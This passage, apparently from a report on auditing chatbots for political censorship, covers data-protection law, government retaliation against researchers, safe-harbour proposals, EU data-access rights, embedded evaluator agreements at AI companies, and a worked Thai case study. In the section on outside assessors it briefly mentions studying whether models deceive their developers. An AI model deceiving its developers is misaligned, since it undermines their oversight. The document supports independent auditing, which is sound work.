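The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions. A donated conversation about a protest will often reveal them, so researchers need explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as a law that permits scientific research with safeguards. The GDPR still applies after researchers remove the donor's name from a chat history if someone could identify the donor from the rest of the text.

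The GDPR applies to a research team based in the EU even when the donor lives elsewhere. The team also has duties to people a donor mentions, although it may not have to inform each of them if doing so would take disproportionate effort. A donor's consent does not cover these people, which is another reason to accept only selected conversations.

Researchers also cannot guarantee that a court will never demand their records. For an oral history project at Boston College, interviewers recorded former members of Northern Irish paramilitary groups and promised to keep the recordings secret until the speakers died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting on a British request, subpoenaed some of the interviews, and the college eventually had to hand over several. It is safest to have nothing that identifies a participant when such a demand arrives, so auditors should delete contact details as soon as they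 no longer need them.

### Retaliation by governments

Governments can pressure researchers without accusing them of a crime. On 23 December 2025, the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans involved in regulating or studying online platforms. They were the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse.

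Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organising efforts to force American platforms to suppress views they opposed. HateAid's directors called the ban an act of repression, and the Global Disinformation Index called it government censorship. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred officials from detaining him.

The government's complaint was about pressure on platforms, not audits of language models, although Ahmed's group had also tested ChatGPT's answers to simulated teenagers. Auditors who call on an American company to change its model's political answers could still face the same accusation. Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in areas such as fact-checking and online safety. A foreign researcher who hopes to work at an American university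 therefore takes a greater risk than an American colleague on the same project.

Other governments have targeted whole institutions. In March 2021, China sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research centre, as part of its response to EU sanctions over Xinjiang. China accused those on its list of spreading lies, an accusation the institute rejected. Russia declared Yale University an "undesirable organisation" in July 2025, so people in Russia who take part in its activities risk a fine, or prison for a repeat offence. A volunteer in Russia may therefore be in more danger for working with a particular university than for asking a model any of the questions in its audit.

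### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments to people who test their systems in good faith. The legal commitment is not to sue over research that follows published rules, and to waive any terms that prohibit it. The technical commitment is to try not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer an appeal, and to restore any account wrongly suspended.

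The proposal depends on who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbours for security research, but they made that decision themselves. Longpre and colleagues wanted independent bodies, such as universities, to approve researchers in advance or review suspensions afterwards. Independence matters particularly for political audits, because a company could otherwise withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings embarrass it.

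In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to the Federation of American Scientists. OpenAI extended its existing protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, says that none of the seven developers studied offered comprehensive protection.

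HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard framework for its customers on 20 January. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from their terms and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and the framework covers only systems that the company owns or controls. An auditor therefore has to check whether a provider has adopted the framework and whether its definition of AI research includes the study of missing or altered political content.

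These proposals don't fully suit political audits. They borrow from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and often wait about 90 days before publishing. The delay protects the public if criminals could exploit the flaw. It helps much less if a chatbot refuses to discuss an opposition candidate, and during an election it could postpone publication until after the vote. A better rule for political audits would give the company a week or two to check the results and reply.

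A company's promise also cannot protect anyone from criminal law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments protect responsible tests that might produce illegal content. Thailand is unlikely to protect tests that might produce insults to its king, so a safe harbour would mainly help researchers, not participants in restrictive countries.

### Research access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data. This right covers online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through national regulators for data that these services do not publish. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect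 the data. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include effects on elections, public debate and freedom of expression.

A separate provision covers data already public on a platform, but it helps little with chatbots because their answers normally appear only to the person who asked. The right to unpublished data could be far more useful, since a researcher could in principle request counts of filtered answers by subject and language, or records of when a filter changed.

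The EU's Digital Services Act clearly covers some chatbot features inside designated services, such as AI answers in a large search engine. It is less clear how the Act applies to standalone chatbots, because lawmakers wrote it for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate ChatGPT. If a designation covered only the search feature, auditors might still have no right to data about answers that the model gives without searching.

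The right is enforceable, at least for public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. It objected, among other things, that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. A company's terms therefore do not always determine what researchers may do, though people the Act does not protect cannot rely on that decision.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

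Some assessors now work inside AI companies under negotiated agreements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". METR has six people at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

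In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but cannot check it.

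OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

- Transluce has six weeks of access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.
- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for further access.
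- OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request redactions of non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models.
- Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.
- A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings without redactions.

OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

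Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outsiders the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from safety researchers. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The agreements mainly concern safety questions, such as whether models deceive their developers, not political filtering. They could still be a template for political audits, because most evidence of intent is inside the companies. The ban on results from internal-only models would have little effect on an audit of public services, but the rule on employee conversations could keep testimony about a political order from being published if the company refused to confirm it. At a minimum, a political auditor should insist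 on the right to publish results from the public product without approval and to report every redaction and refused request.

### A German team, an American provider and a volunteer in Thailand

Suppose researchers at a German university want to know whether an American chat service answers questions about the Thai monarchy differently for people in Thailand. A volunteer in Bangkok offers to help, and a Thai civil society group is the local partner. The researchers have to consider German and EU data protection law, US computer-misuse law, the provider's terms and Thai speech law. The risks differ for the researchers, the volunteer and the civil society group.

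| Person | Main legal risks | Practices that lower them | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in Bangkok | Prosecution over a prompt or a shared answer | Harmless questions chosen by hand, a right to skip any of them, and no sensitive tests by default | The police may disagree about what is harmless |
| Researcher in Germany | Account suspension, a lawsuit, a US visa ban or arrest on a trip to Thailand | Few requests, plain questions, a public contact address and legal advice for each country | The published findings may themselves provoke a government |
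| Member of the Thai group | Suspicion of working for foreigners or organising an offence | A say in the questions and the power to stop the tests | The group is easy for officials to find |

The researchers should ask all the sensitive questions themselves, in Thai, from their own accounts in Germany. To check whether location matters, they can repeat the questions through a rented server in Bangkok, as ICLab did for websites. Because encryption hides the questions, someone watching the connection would normally see only that it led to a chat service. The questions are therefore safer for the server company than requests to banned websites, though the researchers should still confirm that the server company and the chat provider allow this use.

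The volunteer then asks a few ordinary questions that a Thai lawyer has reviewed, such as who the prime minister is. The team compares the answers with those it gets from German accounts. This would reveal a general difference between Thai and German accounts, but not a filter that applies only when a Thai account asks about the king. The team should report that it has not tested for such a filter rather than persuade the volunteer to ask about the king.

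Some protections used in network measurement do not transfer to audits of language models. Pathfinder's participants never contacted the banned sites, but a chat provider has to receive the auditor's question and may keep a record of who asked it. Thai police might struggle to get that record from an American company, but they could search the volunteer's phone.

The team should store the volunteer's identity separately from the answers, delete it after the last test, and report only the month in which the tests took place. It should also agree with the Thai group on which events would end the volunteer's part, such as a new wave of Section 112 arrests. The researchers could then continue from their own accounts without putting anyone in Bangkok at further risk.
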